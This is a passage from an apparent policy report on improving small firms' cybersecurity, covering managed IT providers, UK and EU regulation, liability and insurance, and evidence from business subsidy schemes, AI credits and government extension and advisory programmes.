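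It is hard to say how common such breaches are. In a survey of 350 managed providers by CyberSmart (2026), which sells them security products, 75% said they had suffered at least one breach in the past year. That figure is less alarming beside the official British survey, in which 63% of information and communication firms reported a breach or attack, including phishing emails. *Major Ransomware Groups Among Biggest Attackers Of MSP Customers* (Alspach, 2026) reports a conference talk in which an executive at CrowdStrike, also a vendor, said one ransomware group had increased its attacks by 134% in a year, with an emphasis on small and medium-sized firms.

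The steps that limit the danger at a shared centre, such as separate credentials for groups of clients, would also help here. Cioffi's company now also checks which outside programs have access to each client's account and switches off those the client doesn't need. AI could do that tedious check well. But an AI agent that repairs faults for every client would need permission to change their systems, so its credential would be even more useful to a thief than the backup program's.

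Governments have started to regulate providers for this reason. EU law already covers managed providers, and Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover some of them, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, says it would also cover data centres and suppliers that the government designates as critical. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Cyber Security & Resilience Bill* says the rules apply only to IT companies that meet a size threshold, so a five-person company that looks after the computers of a town's dentists may be exempt. compliancehub.wiki expected the bill to become law in late 2026 but to have little practical effect until around 2028, when defenders will probably have lost their head start.

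An amendment proposed in March 2026 would add a state support service for smaller regulated companies, including managed providers, alongside the duties. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill 2024-26* lists the amendment but records no decision on it. The service would have a manageable number of clients, each protecting many other firms.

### Making weak security expensive

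Suppliers and their customers would both do more to improve security if bad security cost them more. Murphy and Stone propose letting people sue an organisation that loses their data if it had not followed reasonable security practices. A statute would define the minimum standard, and governments could raise it over time. Governments would also provide security audits for firms without in-house expertise, or pay part of the cost.

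Legal liability and security checks reinforce each other. In the earlier voucher example, a firm lost 100 dollars by buying a security check because most of the benefit went to its customers and suppliers. If lawsuits made the firm bear a quarter of the 400 dollars of harm to those customers and suppliers, it would break even without a voucher. An audit would also tell the owner what the legal minimum requires and leave a record to show a court.

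Murphy and Stone concede that the threat of a lawsuit may have little effect on small firms, which may not know about the risk. Those firms may also have too little money to be worth suing. Under their plan, the organisation that lost the data is the one sued, so a practice whose booking software leaked could be sued for its supplier's mistake. To put pressure on suppliers, the law would have to let the practice recover any damages from the software company, or let patients sue that company directly.

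The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on makers of software and connected equipment. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, since 11 September 2026 a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get Ready*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, that disclosure used to be mostly voluntary. They think the duty may push companies to fix flaws as well as report them.

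According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the full product rules, including security by design, apply from December 2027. They will do little for equipment that small firms already own. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that products sold before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the rules, except those on reporting, unless the maker substantially modifies them. The duty to handle flaws also ends with the product's support period. So the maker of a workshop's ten-year-old router may have to tell the authorities that criminals are exploiting a flaw in it, without having to fix the flaw.

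Many makers do not seem ready even for the parts of the EU Cyber Resilience Act that now apply. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites an industry survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act.

The Act also can't make customers install patches. Security Buzz reported in November that two ransomware groups were exploiting a flaw in Palo Alto Networks' firewall software that the company had fixed in May.

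Insurers could press customers to improve their security by charging more or refusing cover when a firm lacks basic protections. A charity told interviewers for DSIT and the Home Office that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without Cyber Essentials. About 47% of businesses have some cover against cyber risks, but for most it is a clause in a wider policy. Only 10% have a dedicated policy, where detailed security conditions seem most likely. Another 22% didn't know whether they had cover, and owners who have never read their policy won't improve their security because of it.

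Large customers may have more influence on small firms. The share of large businesses that require suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials rose from 10% to 26% in a year, and certification among firms with 10 to 49 staff rose from 5% to 12%. One small firm was looking into certification "purely because clients are asking". Some firms will get certified without changing anything, since 24% of all businesses already report having the required controls but only 5% hold the certificate.

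### Would the market do this unaided?

If suppliers are the right route, the government may not need to be involved. Competing security companies began putting frontier models into their products within months, without any small-firm programme requiring it. Among British firms with 1 to 9 staff, the share with an external security provider rose from 39% to 44% in a year, and the share requiring two-factor authentication rose from 35% to 43%. If there are about a million firms of that size, about 50,000 more had a provider by the end of the year, which is more than the 500 advisers could visit. A public programme might spend much of its money on firms that were about to buy help anyway, and undercut the local IT companies that sell it.

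Other trends in the same survey are less encouraging. Among firms with 10 to 49 staff, the share that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41%, and the share with a security policy fell from 59% to 52%. Buyers also do little to reward careful suppliers. Only 15% of businesses had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. One medium-sized firm asked for two-factor authentication in its new customer database, learned that the product did not support it, and bought it anyway. Murphy and Stone want organisations to check a vendor's record of breaches before signing, but vendors have little reason to publicise that record.

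The main reply to the market view is Ee and Kraprayoon's point that security companies have little reason to build for small, scattered customers. This applies better to workshops with unusual machines than to offices that share the same cloud packages. For those offices, the cost of selling may matter more than the cost of building. Suppose a monitoring service earns its maker 4 pounds a month per firm after running costs, and finding, persuading and connecting each firm costs 200 pounds. The maker needs more than four years to recover that money. If it instead spends 2,000 pounds winning a managed provider that connects its own 100 clients, it spends 20 pounds a firm and recovers the money in five months. A sensible company would therefore sell through providers and leave out firms that have none. In Britain, more than 700,000 businesses have no provider, including 56% of those with 1 to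 9 staff.

A government could pay the 200 pounds for those firms and leave the rest to the market. But unless it could identify those firms in advance, it would also be paying for the 50,000 or so a year that seem to be finding a provider without help.

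## Is price what stops small firms?

The case for subsidies rests on the assumption that small firms would protect themselves better if it cost less. Governments have tested that assumption several times, mostly by subsidising business software and advice, and more recently security. Few of the schemes produced good evidence about their effects on firms, but most counted the firms that came forward.

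### Help to Grow: Digital

The British government budgeted 296 million pounds for Help to Grow: Digital, which paid half the price of new software for a firm's first 12 months, up to 5,000 pounds. It aimed to support 100,000 firms over about three and a half years, a fifth of the roughly 500,000 it thought eligible. The scheme opened in January 2022 and stopped taking applications in February 2023. RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023) gives these figures.

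| Stage | Firms |
|---|---|
| Eligible at the start, by the government's estimate | about 500,000 |
| Target over the whole scheme | 100,000 |
| Applied | 1,507 |
| Received a voucher | 1,377 |
| Used it | 830 |

The scheme ran for only about a year, so it is fairer to compare the 830 firms with a year's share of the target, roughly 29,000. The 830 are still only 3% of that share. The discounts totalled 823,505 pounds, an average of 992 pounds a firm.

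The government first told Parliament that the scheme had cost about 31.4 million pounds. Hollinrake (2024), the minister for small business, corrected the record in a letter that put the final figure at 19.8 million. That is about 23,900 pounds for each voucher used, or 24 pounds of spending for every pound of discount. Most of the money presumably went on the website, approving suppliers and advertising, which would have cost much the same with more users. If 100,000 firms had used the scheme, the 19 million pounds not spent on discounts would have come to 190 pounds per firm.

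RSM UK Consulting found that many firms had never heard of the scheme, despite a national campaign on radio, in print and on social media. Firms most often heard of it from a software company, which usually meant they were already looking to buy software. Bad administration doesn't explain the low take-up. One interviewee said firms could learn whether they were eligible "in the time it took to make a cup of coffee", and 94% of users who answered a follow-up survey found the voucher easy to redeem.

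The firms that did come to the scheme tended to know what they wanted. Of 17 users who discussed their reasons in interviews, 15 had come for a particular product. Only about a third of the applicants surveyed used the website's guides and comparison tools, and the most common reason the others gave for skipping them was that they already knew the material. The government had aimed the scheme at firms that knew little about software and had planned to offer them one-to-one advice, but it closed the scheme before the advice was ready. In the survey, 48% of respondents said they had needed extra help to get the software working with their other systems, and most of those got it from the seller.

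The rules also kept firms out. Until late July 2022 a firm needed at least five staff, yet firms with fewer than five made 46% of all successful applications in the scheme's remaining months. At first the vouchers covered only customer-records and accounting software. Online-selling software was added in July, but some of the best-known brands were missing. Firms already using a product often struggled to use the voucher to upgrade it. Some firms that looked at the scheme but didn't apply had wanted something it did not offer, such as cyber security software.

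### Would they have bought it anyway?

In the follow-up survey, 75% said they would not have bought the software without the voucher. This is the best evidence for the scheme, but it is weak. Only 106 firms answered, 9% of those asked, and many of the questions about the software had 84 answers. There was no comparison group, because the government dropped that part of the evaluation when it closed the scheme. Firms that were pleased with the discount were probably more likely to answer the survey and to credit the discount for their purchase. In the interviews, 6 of 17 users (35%) said they would have bought the product anyway.

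Each additional purchase, meaning one that would not have happened without the scheme, cost about £31,800 if 75% of purchases were additional and about £36,900 if 65% were. The doubt about that share matters much less here than the small number of users.

### How many firms say that price is the obstacle

The evaluation also included an online survey of 1,003 owners and managers, most of whom had nothing to do with the scheme. Three-quarters were willing to adopt new technology. These 757 respondents could give more than one answer when asked what was stopping them.

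| Obstacle | Share of willing firms |
|---|---|
| The software is too expensive | 45% |
| Doesn't know which software to choose | 38% |
| The software it needs is too specialist | 19% |
| Doesn't know where to get the software | 18% |

Price was the most common obstacle, named by 45% of the 757 firms that wanted new software, but those firms were only 34% of all 1,003 surveyed. The rest either didn't want new software or named a different obstacle. The sample came from an online database, so it probably leaves out the owners who are least comfortable with computers.

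If a third of the 500,000 eligible firms were waiting for a lower price, about 170,000 should have been interested in half-price software, but fewer than 1% of that number applied. Many never heard of the offer, and others may have found the price too high even after the discount. But people also tend to say "too expensive" when they mean that something isn't worth the trouble.

The trouble can be put in the same units as the price. What a firm gives up to adopt a tool is roughly

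(1 − *s*) × *P* + *h* × *w*

where *P* is the price, *s* is the share that the subsidy pays, *h* is the hours the firm spends choosing, installing and learning the tool, and *w* is what an hour of the owner's time is worth. The average accounting voucher was worth 58 pounds, so the software cost about 116 pounds. Suppose that switching takes 20 hours, worth 25 pounds each. (The hours and their value are illustrative.) The firm's total cost is then 616 pounds without the voucher and 558 with it, a fall of 9%. The average voucher for customer-records software was worth 1,346 pounds. If that switch takes 40 hours, the voucher cuts the total from about 3,690 pounds to 2,350, or 36%.

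A discount therefore helps most with expensive tools that are quick to set up, but most basic security measures are cheap and slow to set up. Two-factor authentication is usually free, so the burden on the firm is nearly all *h*. One owner in the evaluation needed better accounting software but wouldn't switch without in-person help, fearing "headaches and time we just don't have".

### Growth Vouchers: the same discount, far more applicants

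Growth Vouchers, an earlier British scheme that also paid half the cost, did much better at attracting firms. It took applications from January 2014 to March 2015 and gave firms up to 2,000 pounds towards business advice from private consultants. To enter the main trial, a firm had to be in England, have fewer than 50 staff, and not have paid for strategic advice in the previous three years.

*Growth Vouchers Programme Evaluation* (Adams, Davies and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than 28,000 firms completed the Growth Vouchers application process. That is around 1,900 a month, against about 120 a month for Help to Grow: Digital. Both schemes paid half the cost, so the size of the discount can't explain the gap.

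Promotion probably explains a good deal of it. BIT, a consultancy that helped design the scheme, worked with the tax authority to send firms several versions of a letter about it. The letters brought in 9,000 extra sign-ups, more than any other form of marketing, and the best version got 50% more firms to click through than an ordinary letter did. An owner who would delete an unexpected email about free security help is likely to open a letter from the tax authority. Deadlines seem to matter too. What Works Growth's *Lessons for business support schemes from a large RCT in the UK* reports that about a third of all applications came in the last month, during a large marketing campaign.

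Getting firms to use the vouchers was harder. They used only about one in three, or roughly 7,000, worth about 12 million pounds at the average claim of 1,714 pounds. Adams and colleagues asked firms in the first group of applicants why they had not used their vouchers. Some 40% could not find a suitable supplier, 36% could not afford their half, and 32% had no time to look. About a third of these applicants, again, gave price as a reason.

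The scheme assigned some applicants to an online questionnaire and others to a conversation with an adviser, by phone or face to face. Firms that had to arrange a conversation were more likely to drop out, but among firms that received a voucher, those that had spoken to an adviser were much more likely to use it. This may be partly because less committed firms had already dropped out of the conversation group.

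### What the random draw showed

Growth Vouchers is unusual because it allocated vouchers at random. Every applicant received an assessment, and three-quarters also received a voucher. The rest served as a control group, so the organisers could compare otherwise similar firms with and without vouchers.

The comparison helps show what firms would have bought anyway. Among voucher users, 15% said they would have paid full price for the same advice. If many more had been about to buy it anyway, firms in the control group should have bought it elsewhere, and so used more outside advice than the voucher group. Adams and colleagues found no significant difference in the first six months. The survey's control group had only 319 firms, so a modest difference could have been missed, but this is better evidence of additionality than anything from Help to Grow: Digital.

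Nunez Chaim, Overman and Riom (2024), in *Does subsidising business advice improve firm performance?*, used tax and survey records on a trial that offered vouchers to 15,207 firms. They found that the scheme raised turnover by 8.2%, but only in the short term. BIT puts the gain at £73,120 per firm in the first year and says it had disappeared by the second. There was no effect on employment. The extra sales may have been taken from competitors without vouchers, since most of the firms that used them served local markets.

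Nunez Chaim and colleagues then analysed the same scheme by matching voucher users with similar-looking firms that had no voucher, as evaluators usually have to. That method wrongly showed lasting gains in turnover and jobs. Firms that use a programme tend to be ones that would have done well anyway, which is a reason to distrust most success stories about business support, including those from security programmes. According to BIT, a review of 700 evaluations of business advice found only 23 that met a minimum standard, and six of those showed gains in productivity or employment.

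Security advice may well follow the same pattern as marketing advice. A consultant who checks a joinery business once will find the faults it has that week. A year later the firm has new staff, a new router and newly published flaws to deal with, and the voucher has paid for no help with any of them.

### Free to the firm: Spain and Singapore

Some foreign schemes have reached a far larger share of firms. RSM UK Consulting compared several of them with Help to Grow: Digital.

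| Scheme | What the firm pays | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Help to Grow: Digital (Britain) | Half | 830 firms in about a year |
| Growth Vouchers (England) | Half | About 7,000 firms, from 14 months of applications |
| SMEs Go Digital (Singapore) | 20% or 30% | More than 80,000 firms in about five years |
| Kit Digital (Spain) | Nothing | 60,000 requests and 8,000 grants in its first three and a half months |

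In Spain's Kit Digital, a firm with 10 to 49 staff could get up to 12,000 euros of software and services, one with 3 to 9 staff up to 6,000 euros, and a smaller one up to 2,000 euros. The firm paid nothing, and the supplier claimed the money from the state after providing the service. By the end of June 2022, the number of requests was equal to about 60% of the number of Spanish firms with 10 to 49 staff.

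Price surely matters, and going from paying half to paying nothing probably matters more than the amount saved would suggest, because an owner who pays nothing has much less to decide. But the Spanish rules also changed who did the work. A supplier that can earn 12,000 euros from a customer who pays nothing will find that customer and set up the product. British suppliers earned only an ordinary sale when a customer came through a government web page, and most of the suppliers interviewed did not see the increase in sales they had expected.

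The Spanish figures are early, and they count requests and approvals, not firms using what they received. When software is free, some owners will accept products they never open, and some sellers will supply whatever uses up the grant. The grants are also expensive, since 60,000 of them at 12,000 euros each would cost 720 million euros. British officials kept their scheme narrow partly because of public anger about fraud in pandemic support, and RSM UK Consulting notes that the foreign schemes may carry more risk of fraud.

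Singapore falls between the two. Its scheme paid 70% of the cost in most sectors and 80% for food and retail, up to 30,000 Singapore dollars, and offered digital consultants and a long list of products. A firm could receive several grants. By March 2022 about 27% of Singapore's small and medium-sized firms had used the scheme, but it had been running since 2017 and had more than 500 million Singapore dollars in funding. Help to Grow: Digital may have had similar take-up to Singapore's scheme after one year, but the British government did not wait to see whether it would grow.

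Giving firms more choice does not seem to be enough by itself to get many of them to take up support. Scotland offered interest-free loans of £5,000 to £100,000 for digital projects and let firms pick any supplier. A little over 200 firms borrowed. But a loan has to be repaid, so it barely lowers the price.

Some software suppliers told the evaluators that tax relief would work better than vouchers, and pointed to Australia, which let small firms deduct an extra 20% of their spending on digital tools, including cyber security. Tax relief needs no separate application and covers any product, but the discount is small and mostly goes to firms that were buying anyway. For a company paying 25% tax, an extra 20% deduction is worth 5% of the price, so a firm that spends 1,000 dollars on security gets 50 dollars back several months later.

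### A discount on security itself

Britain is now trying a subsidy for security. On 3 November 2026 the government took 75% off the price of Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, for firms with fewer than 250 staff. They now pay between 80 and 125 pounds plus tax, according to DCMS, which puts the full price at 320 to 500 pounds. EconoTimes' *UK Offers Eligible Smaller Businesses 75% Off Cyber Essentials* (2026) adds that the discount is for a firm's first certificate only. (Whether the certificate prevents attacks is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

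Chapman (2026) reports in *UK SMEs offered 75% discount on Cyber Essentials certification* that the fund behind the discount is 2.4 million pounds. Each discount costs the government 240 to 375 pounds, so the fund can subsidise 6,400 to 10,000 certificates before administration costs. That is at most 0.7% of the 1.4 million British businesses with staff.

Certification was already growing at about that rate without a subsidy. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a record 61,430 certificates, up 20%, or about 10,000, on the year before. Some of those went to large organisations or to firms taking a second, higher-level certificate. Even so, the government could spend the whole fund on firms that would have paid full price, and gain hardly any extra security. To check whether this was happening, it would need to count first-time certificates among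 small firms and compare the growth with the trend before November. Better still, it could copy Growth Vouchers and offer the discount by letter to a random half of eligible firms.

The certificate fee is also only part of what a firm spends. If an accountancy practice needs 15 hours to answer the questions and change its settings, at 25 pounds an hour, the discount cuts its total by 35%, from 695 pounds to 455. If a workshop also has to spend 1,000 pounds replacing a router and an old computer, the discount cuts its total by only 14%, from 1,695 pounds to 1,455. The subsidy covers the smallest share of the cost for firms whose equipment is in the worst state.

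The NCSC says small organisations typically lack the knowledge, resources or motivation to improve their security, and that the government's existing help doesn't reach enough of them. A cheaper certificate deals with part of the resource shortage. Motivation can come from customers. One small firm in the official survey was looking into certification only because its clients had asked.

A second offer announced on the same day takes account of this. More than 230 organisations that signed the government's Cyber Resilience Pledge can nominate small suppliers for free certification, and selected suppliers also get a free adviser. EconoTimes reports a separate grant of up to 7 million pounds for the offer, nearly three times the discount fund. If each nominated firm received a certificate and 1,000 pounds' worth of an adviser's time, the grant would cover about 5,000 firms. But a firm that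 sells only to private customers, such as a joinery business that fits kitchens, has nobody to nominate it.

The free offer also comes with a person to help and a customer who wants the result, while the discount only lowers the price. Comparing take-up of the two will be useful even though the firms differ, provided the government publishes the figures separately.

### What past subsidies predict for AI credits

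Credits such as those OpenAI offers through Daybreak make a model free for firms that qualify. Suppose a check of a small firm's systems uses 168 dollars of computing, and the owner spends 12 hours, valued at 30 dollars each, connecting the model, reading its findings and acting on them. The credit cuts the firm's cost from 528 dollars to 360. The remaining two-thirds is the time of an owner who is already busy.

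A credit that firms have to find and apply for would probably reach very few of them. If firms responded as they did to Help to Grow: Digital, about 2,300 of the 1.4 million British firms with staff would use one in the first year. Most would be firms that already knew what they wanted, such as a small software company with code to scan, and fairly few would be dental practices. Many firms that obtained a credit would let it expire, as 40% did with Help to Grow vouchers and about two-thirds did with Growth Vouchers. The sum announced would therefore be a poor measure of the protection it bought.

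Running the scheme could easily cost more than the computing. Help to Grow: Digital spent about 19 million pounds on everything except discounts. If a credit scheme had the same overheads and each user's check cost around 130 pounds, it would need nearly 150,000 users before it spent as much on checks as on administration. A government would do better to send the offer through an existing channel, such as the tax authority's letters or the online services for filing accounts.

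AI could improve on the old schemes in one respect, because it can help firms choose software and get it working at any hour. Among willing firms, 38% did not know which software to choose, and about half of the users surveyed needed help to make theirs work. If AI cut the owner's 12 hours to 4, the time saved and the credit together would reduce the firm's cost from 528 dollars to 120, a much bigger drop than the credit gives alone. But an owner only gets this help after signing up, and more than 99% of eligible firms never applied to Help to Grow: Digital.

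The British government seems to recognise that price is only one of the obstacles for small firms. On 1 December 2026 it announced a partnership with 17 technology and finance companies, which provide the discounts (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses*, 2026). Among accounting-software companies, Xero offers 95% off for six months and Intuit offers 75% off for a year, both with help to get started. Microsoft offers free security checks and a 30-day plan for adopting AI. The announcement lists the obstacles as not knowing where to look, worries about cost and risk, and a lack of skills and confidence.

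Familiar brands and help with setting up are clear improvements on the 2022 scheme. But the discounts are still temporary, and users of Help to Grow: Digital complained about having to pay the full price after 12 months. A firm that drops its accounting software when the offer ends can return to spreadsheets, but one that drops its security monitoring is left unprotected and may still believe it is being monitored.

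A government could apply the most effective part of Kit Digital to security by paying suppliers to do the work at no charge to the firm. The local IT company would connect the model, make the changes and claim a fixed fee, which would give it a reason to telephone owners who never answer letters. To discourage the obvious abuses, the scheme could hold back half the fee until a scan some weeks later shows that two-step login is still switched on. It should also pay for work on the products a firm already has, because most of the faults are there. A credit that only buys one developer's models cannot cover that work.

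## Does hands-on help change what small firms do?

Extension programmes are based on the assumption that an owner who never applied for a voucher will still change something when someone comes to help. Governments have paid for such help in factories for decades, and economists have studied the results fairly closely. These studies cover productivity, energy use and general management rather than security, so they can show whether advice changes how a firm works but not whether it prevents breaches.

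### Firms that ask for help are different

An owner who rings an adviser may be ambitious, and the firm would probably have grown anyway. Or the firm may be in trouble, and would have shrunk. Either way, comparing helped firms with the rest mixes two things together:

observed gap = effect of the help + gap that would have existed without it

The second term is selection bias. Suppose helped firms grow 9% over five years and the others grow 5%. If the helped firms would have grown 8% without the advice, the advice caused one point of the four-point gap and selection bias accounts for the other three.

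The effect of security advice is especially hard to measure because a break-in is itself a reason to ask for help. Cincinnati Crane & Hoist, an Ohio manufacturer, worked with advisers after a phishing attack in 2017, according to *Cybersecurity Services* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Comparing such firms before and after the advice would overstate its benefit, since most firms that suffer an attack one year don't suffer another the next.

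Researchers can shrink the second term in several ways. They can compare helped firms with others of the same size and industry, but this removes only the differences they can measure. They can compare how much each firm changed instead of where it ended up. This removes the effect of anything permanent about a firm, such as a good manager, but not of a recent decision to expand that also led the owner to call an adviser. They can also look for a chance factor, such as being near an advice centre, that makes help more likely but does not otherwise affect growth.

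They can also draw lots to decide which firms get help. This makes the second term zero on average, even for differences nobody measured, though with only a few dozen firms the groups can still differ by chance.

### The Manufacturing Extension Partnership

The closest thing small American firms have to farm extension is the Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP), which Congress created in 1988 and NIST oversees. It began with three centres and had become a national system by the mid-1990s. An adviser might assess a whole business, help its staff with one problem, such as the layout of a production line, or bring several manufacturers together to compare methods.

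*Evaluating the Impact of Manufacturing Extension Services on Establishment Performance* (Lipscomb, Youtie and colleagues, 2017) puts the programme's total annual budget at about $300 million. A third was federal money, and most of the rest came from state funds and client fees. The centres served 7,000 to 8,000 clients a year, at an average cost of about $40,000 per client. Around 86% of the plants in the programme's records had fewer than 250 staff.

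A review of past evaluations in the National Academies' *21st Century Manufacturing* (2013) describes centres as trying to reach many manufacturers, earn enough revenue and make a difference to the firms they serve. Because centres charge fees, the need for revenue gives them a reason to prefer a client with 150 staff to a workshop with ten.

The network still has nearly 1,400 advisers and other experts at more than 450 locations, according to NIST, but its funding is uncertain. In October 2025 NIST's acting director wrote that the agency would end the programme because it did not fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's priorities (IndustryWeek's *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress’ Allocation*). Lutnick had called the programme "outdated" at a Senate hearing because new technology is "AI-driven, automated" (Today's Medical Developments).

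Congress provided $175 million for 2026 anyway. Sponsors of a bill to protect the programme accuse the Commerce Department of withholding the money (Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *Defend American Manufacturing Act*). They say nearly 90% of centres have frozen hiring or laid off staff, and that the president's 2027 budget would end the funding. But in September NIST (2026) awarded more than $30 million to centres in 11 states and Puerto Rico. Ohio's funding also returned, though the state manufacturers' association replaced the state as operator (Putre (2026), in *Ohio Manufacturing Extension Partnership Funding Restored*).

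The centres already offer security help. An adviser guides the firm through a self-assessment against NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used set of good practices. The firm gets a list of gaps, a plan for closing them and a plan for handling an attack. New Jersey's centre does the first assessment free and charges for later work, according to NJMEP's *Cybersecurity Compliance Services*. Defence suppliers, which must meet the military's security rules, are important customers. NIST says the centres have directly helped more than 1,100 of them since 2017. There seem to be no public figures on how many of those firms closed the gaps listed in their plans.

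### Did the advice make factories more productive?

Jarmin (1999), in *Evaluating the impact of manufacturing extension on productivity growth*, set the pattern for later studies. Jarmin, an economist at the US Census Bureau, found the centres' early clients in census records and compared their growth between 1987 and 1992 with that of other plants. In simplified form, the comparison was

*g* = *a* + *d* × *client* + *b* × *k* + *c* × *n* + error

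where *g* is the growth in a plant's output per worker, *client* is 1 if a centre helped the plant and 0 otherwise, *k* is the growth in its equipment per worker and *n* is the growth in its staff. Including *k* matters because a plant that buys a new machine will produce more per worker whether or not an adviser called. The estimate of interest is *d*, the extra growth that goes with being a client.

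The equation cannot account for ambition, and Jarmin found signs that clients differed from other plants to begin with. Plants with fast-growing sales but below-average productivity were more likely to become clients. Jarmin therefore also used plants' locations to estimate the effect. Few areas had a centre at the time, so whether a plant's metropolitan area had one helped to predict whether the plant became a client. Estimates from the different versions ranged from 3.4% to 16% more productivity growth over the five years, or roughly 0.7% to 3% a year.

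Two follow-up studies had similar results. *Manufacturing Extension And Productivity Dynamics* found that the gains came at the right time for the advice to have caused them. *Government Technical Assistance Programs And Plant Survival* (1999) found that advice made single-plant firms more likely to survive, but not plants owned by larger companies, perhaps because those could already get help from head office.

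The evidence is weaker for the years after the programme had spread across the country. Ordowich, Cheney and colleagues studied 1997 to 2002 in *Evaluating the Impact of MEP Services on Establishment Performance* (2012) and called their results inconclusive. Location no longer predicted which firms became clients, so Jarmin's correction stopped working. This was probably because almost every firm had a centre within reach by then.

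Lipscomb and colleagues, whose study NIST commissioned, added the years up to 2007. They started with 38,067 manufacturers that the centres had helped, but could confidently identify only about 7,500 of them in the census records. The other 30,000 or so were probably counted as unadvised firms in the comparison group. Because that group had more than 300,000 plants, the misplaced clients would make up at most about a tenth of it and shrink the estimate of any real effect by about a tenth.

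The table shows how much more productive clients became than non-clients. The first two columns compare plants that started the period equally productive, and the last compares how much each plant's productivity changed. A † means that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in 20.

| Staff at the plant | 1997–2002, same starting point | 2002–2007, same starting point | 2002–2007, change over the period |
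|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | 5.3% † | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| 20 to 99 | 1.2% | −0.6% | 0.3% |
| 100 to 249 | −1.2% | −7.7% † | −6.3% † |
| 250 to 499 | 0.4% | −7.2% † | −7.2% |
| 500 or more | −0.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| All plants | 1.9% † | −1.4% | 1.1% |

Lipscomb and colleagues' three estimates for the smallest plants are all positive, but only the 5.3% estimate is clearly distinguishable from chance. They still conclude that these plants gained under every method. When they applied the second method to 1997–2002, clients as a whole did worse than non-clients.

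Factories with 100 to 249 staff probably called an adviser when they were already in difficulty, and the method could not remove that difference. This would explain why the table shows advice making them 6% to 8% less productive. If selection can produce a false loss of 7%, it can also produce a false gain of 3%. Lipscomb and colleagues tried several corrections for selection, including the plant's age and how rural its county was, and found none that worked for the whole period.

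If the 3% increase is real, a ten-person plant producing about $110,000 of value per worker would gain $33,000 a year, enough to cover the average cost of serving a client in about 15 months.

The type of advice seems to have mattered too. Hours spent on engineering and business services, which mostly aim to raise sales, were associated with higher productivity, but hours spent on cutting costs had no measurable effect. The cost-cutting group included quality systems, staff organisation and information technology, and security work would belong there too.

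Clients were also 18% less likely to close between 1997 and 2007. The true effect is probably smaller, because a plant that closed in 1998 had hardly any time to become a client.

### Half the advice on energy

The US Department of Energy's Industrial Assessment Centers kept records of whether firms followed their advice, which productivity studies don't show. Since 1976, teams of engineering students and their professors have given small and medium-sized manufacturers free energy audits. A team studies the plant's energy bills, visits to interview managers and take measurements, then sends a report with specific recommendations. Six to nine months later, someone phones to ask which recommendations the plant has carried out, and why it hasn't carried out the others.

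Anderson and Newell (2004), in *Information programs for technology adoption*, analysed 38,920 recommendations made to 9,034 plants between 1981 and 2000. The average plant had 170 staff. The average recommendation cost $7,400 to carry out and saved an estimated $5,600 a year, so it paid for itself in about 16 months. Plants adopted 53% of the recommendations. Judging by how many plants Anderson and Newell had to drop from part of their analysis, about one in five adopted every recommendation and another one in five adopted none.

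| Type of change | Average years to pay back | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Motors and air compressors | 1.2 | 60% |
| Ovens, furnaces and boilers | 1.0 | 56% |
| Lighting and buildings | 1.5 | 51% |
| Operations, such as maintenance and scheduling | 0.9 | 50% |
| Steam, heat recovery and cooling | 1.2 | 44% |
| Redesigning a process | 1.4 | 38% |

Changes to operations were the cheapest on average, at $2,600, and paid back fastest, yet plants refused half of them. Among recommendations with the same payback, a plant was about ten percentage points less likely to accept a change to its operations than a change to its lighting. Anderson and Newell suggest that the auditors left out some costs, such as stopping production for a while. A new motor also requires less effort from people than a new routine does.

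At the typical plant, a project had to pay for itself within 1.2 years, which is equivalent to requiring a return of about 80% a year on a project that lasts ten years. Other surveys of managers report similar cut-offs for all kinds of investment, so this was not specific to energy. Even when the payback was almost immediate, plants adopted only about 70% of the recommendations.

Managers said they were still considering 27% of the rejected projects. They said 7% were too expensive to start, 7% lacked staff to carry them out, 7% ran into cash-flow trouble, and 5% would happen later. They called only 6% "not worthwhile". If an adviser had stayed to do the work, and every project that was under consideration, postponed or short of staff had gone ahead, adoption would have risen from 53% to about 71%. That is an upper limit, because some managers who said they were still considering a project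 may have meant no.

Anderson and Newell deal with selection by comparing different recommendations made to the same plant, so differences between eager and reluctant owners don't affect the comparison. This works well for learning which advice plants follow, but it can't show how much they would have done without an audit, because there was no comparison group of unaudited plants. The 53% adoption rate also includes projects that a manager promised on the phone to finish within a year. Everyone in the data had asked for the audit, and owners who had not asked would probably adopt less.

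The audits look fairly cheap relative to the savings. Universities received about $7,000 for each audit, but the programme's whole budget of $7 million for roughly 500 audits a year works out at $14,000 each. The average plant spent $11,300 on changes that the auditors expected to save $11,000 a year, or nearly $44,000 over five years after subtracting the plant's spending. At that rate, the programme would have paid for itself if audits had caused a third of the changes. If plants actually saved only 65% of the estimates, about what studies of other energy programmes have found, audits would have needed to cause 57% of the changes.

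### Three trials that drew lots

Three randomised trials tested much more intensive advice, and their results come mainly from two papers. *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie, 2020) reports the Colombian trial and summarises an earlier one in India by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* (Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar, 2018) reports the Mexican trial.

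| Trial | Firms | Help | Cost per firm | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17 textile firms | Intensive one-to-one consulting by an international company | $75,000 after a discount, up to $250,000 at market price | Productivity up 17% |
| Mexico | 432 firms, with advice for 150 | Four hours a week for a year | About $12,000 | About 50% more employees five years later |
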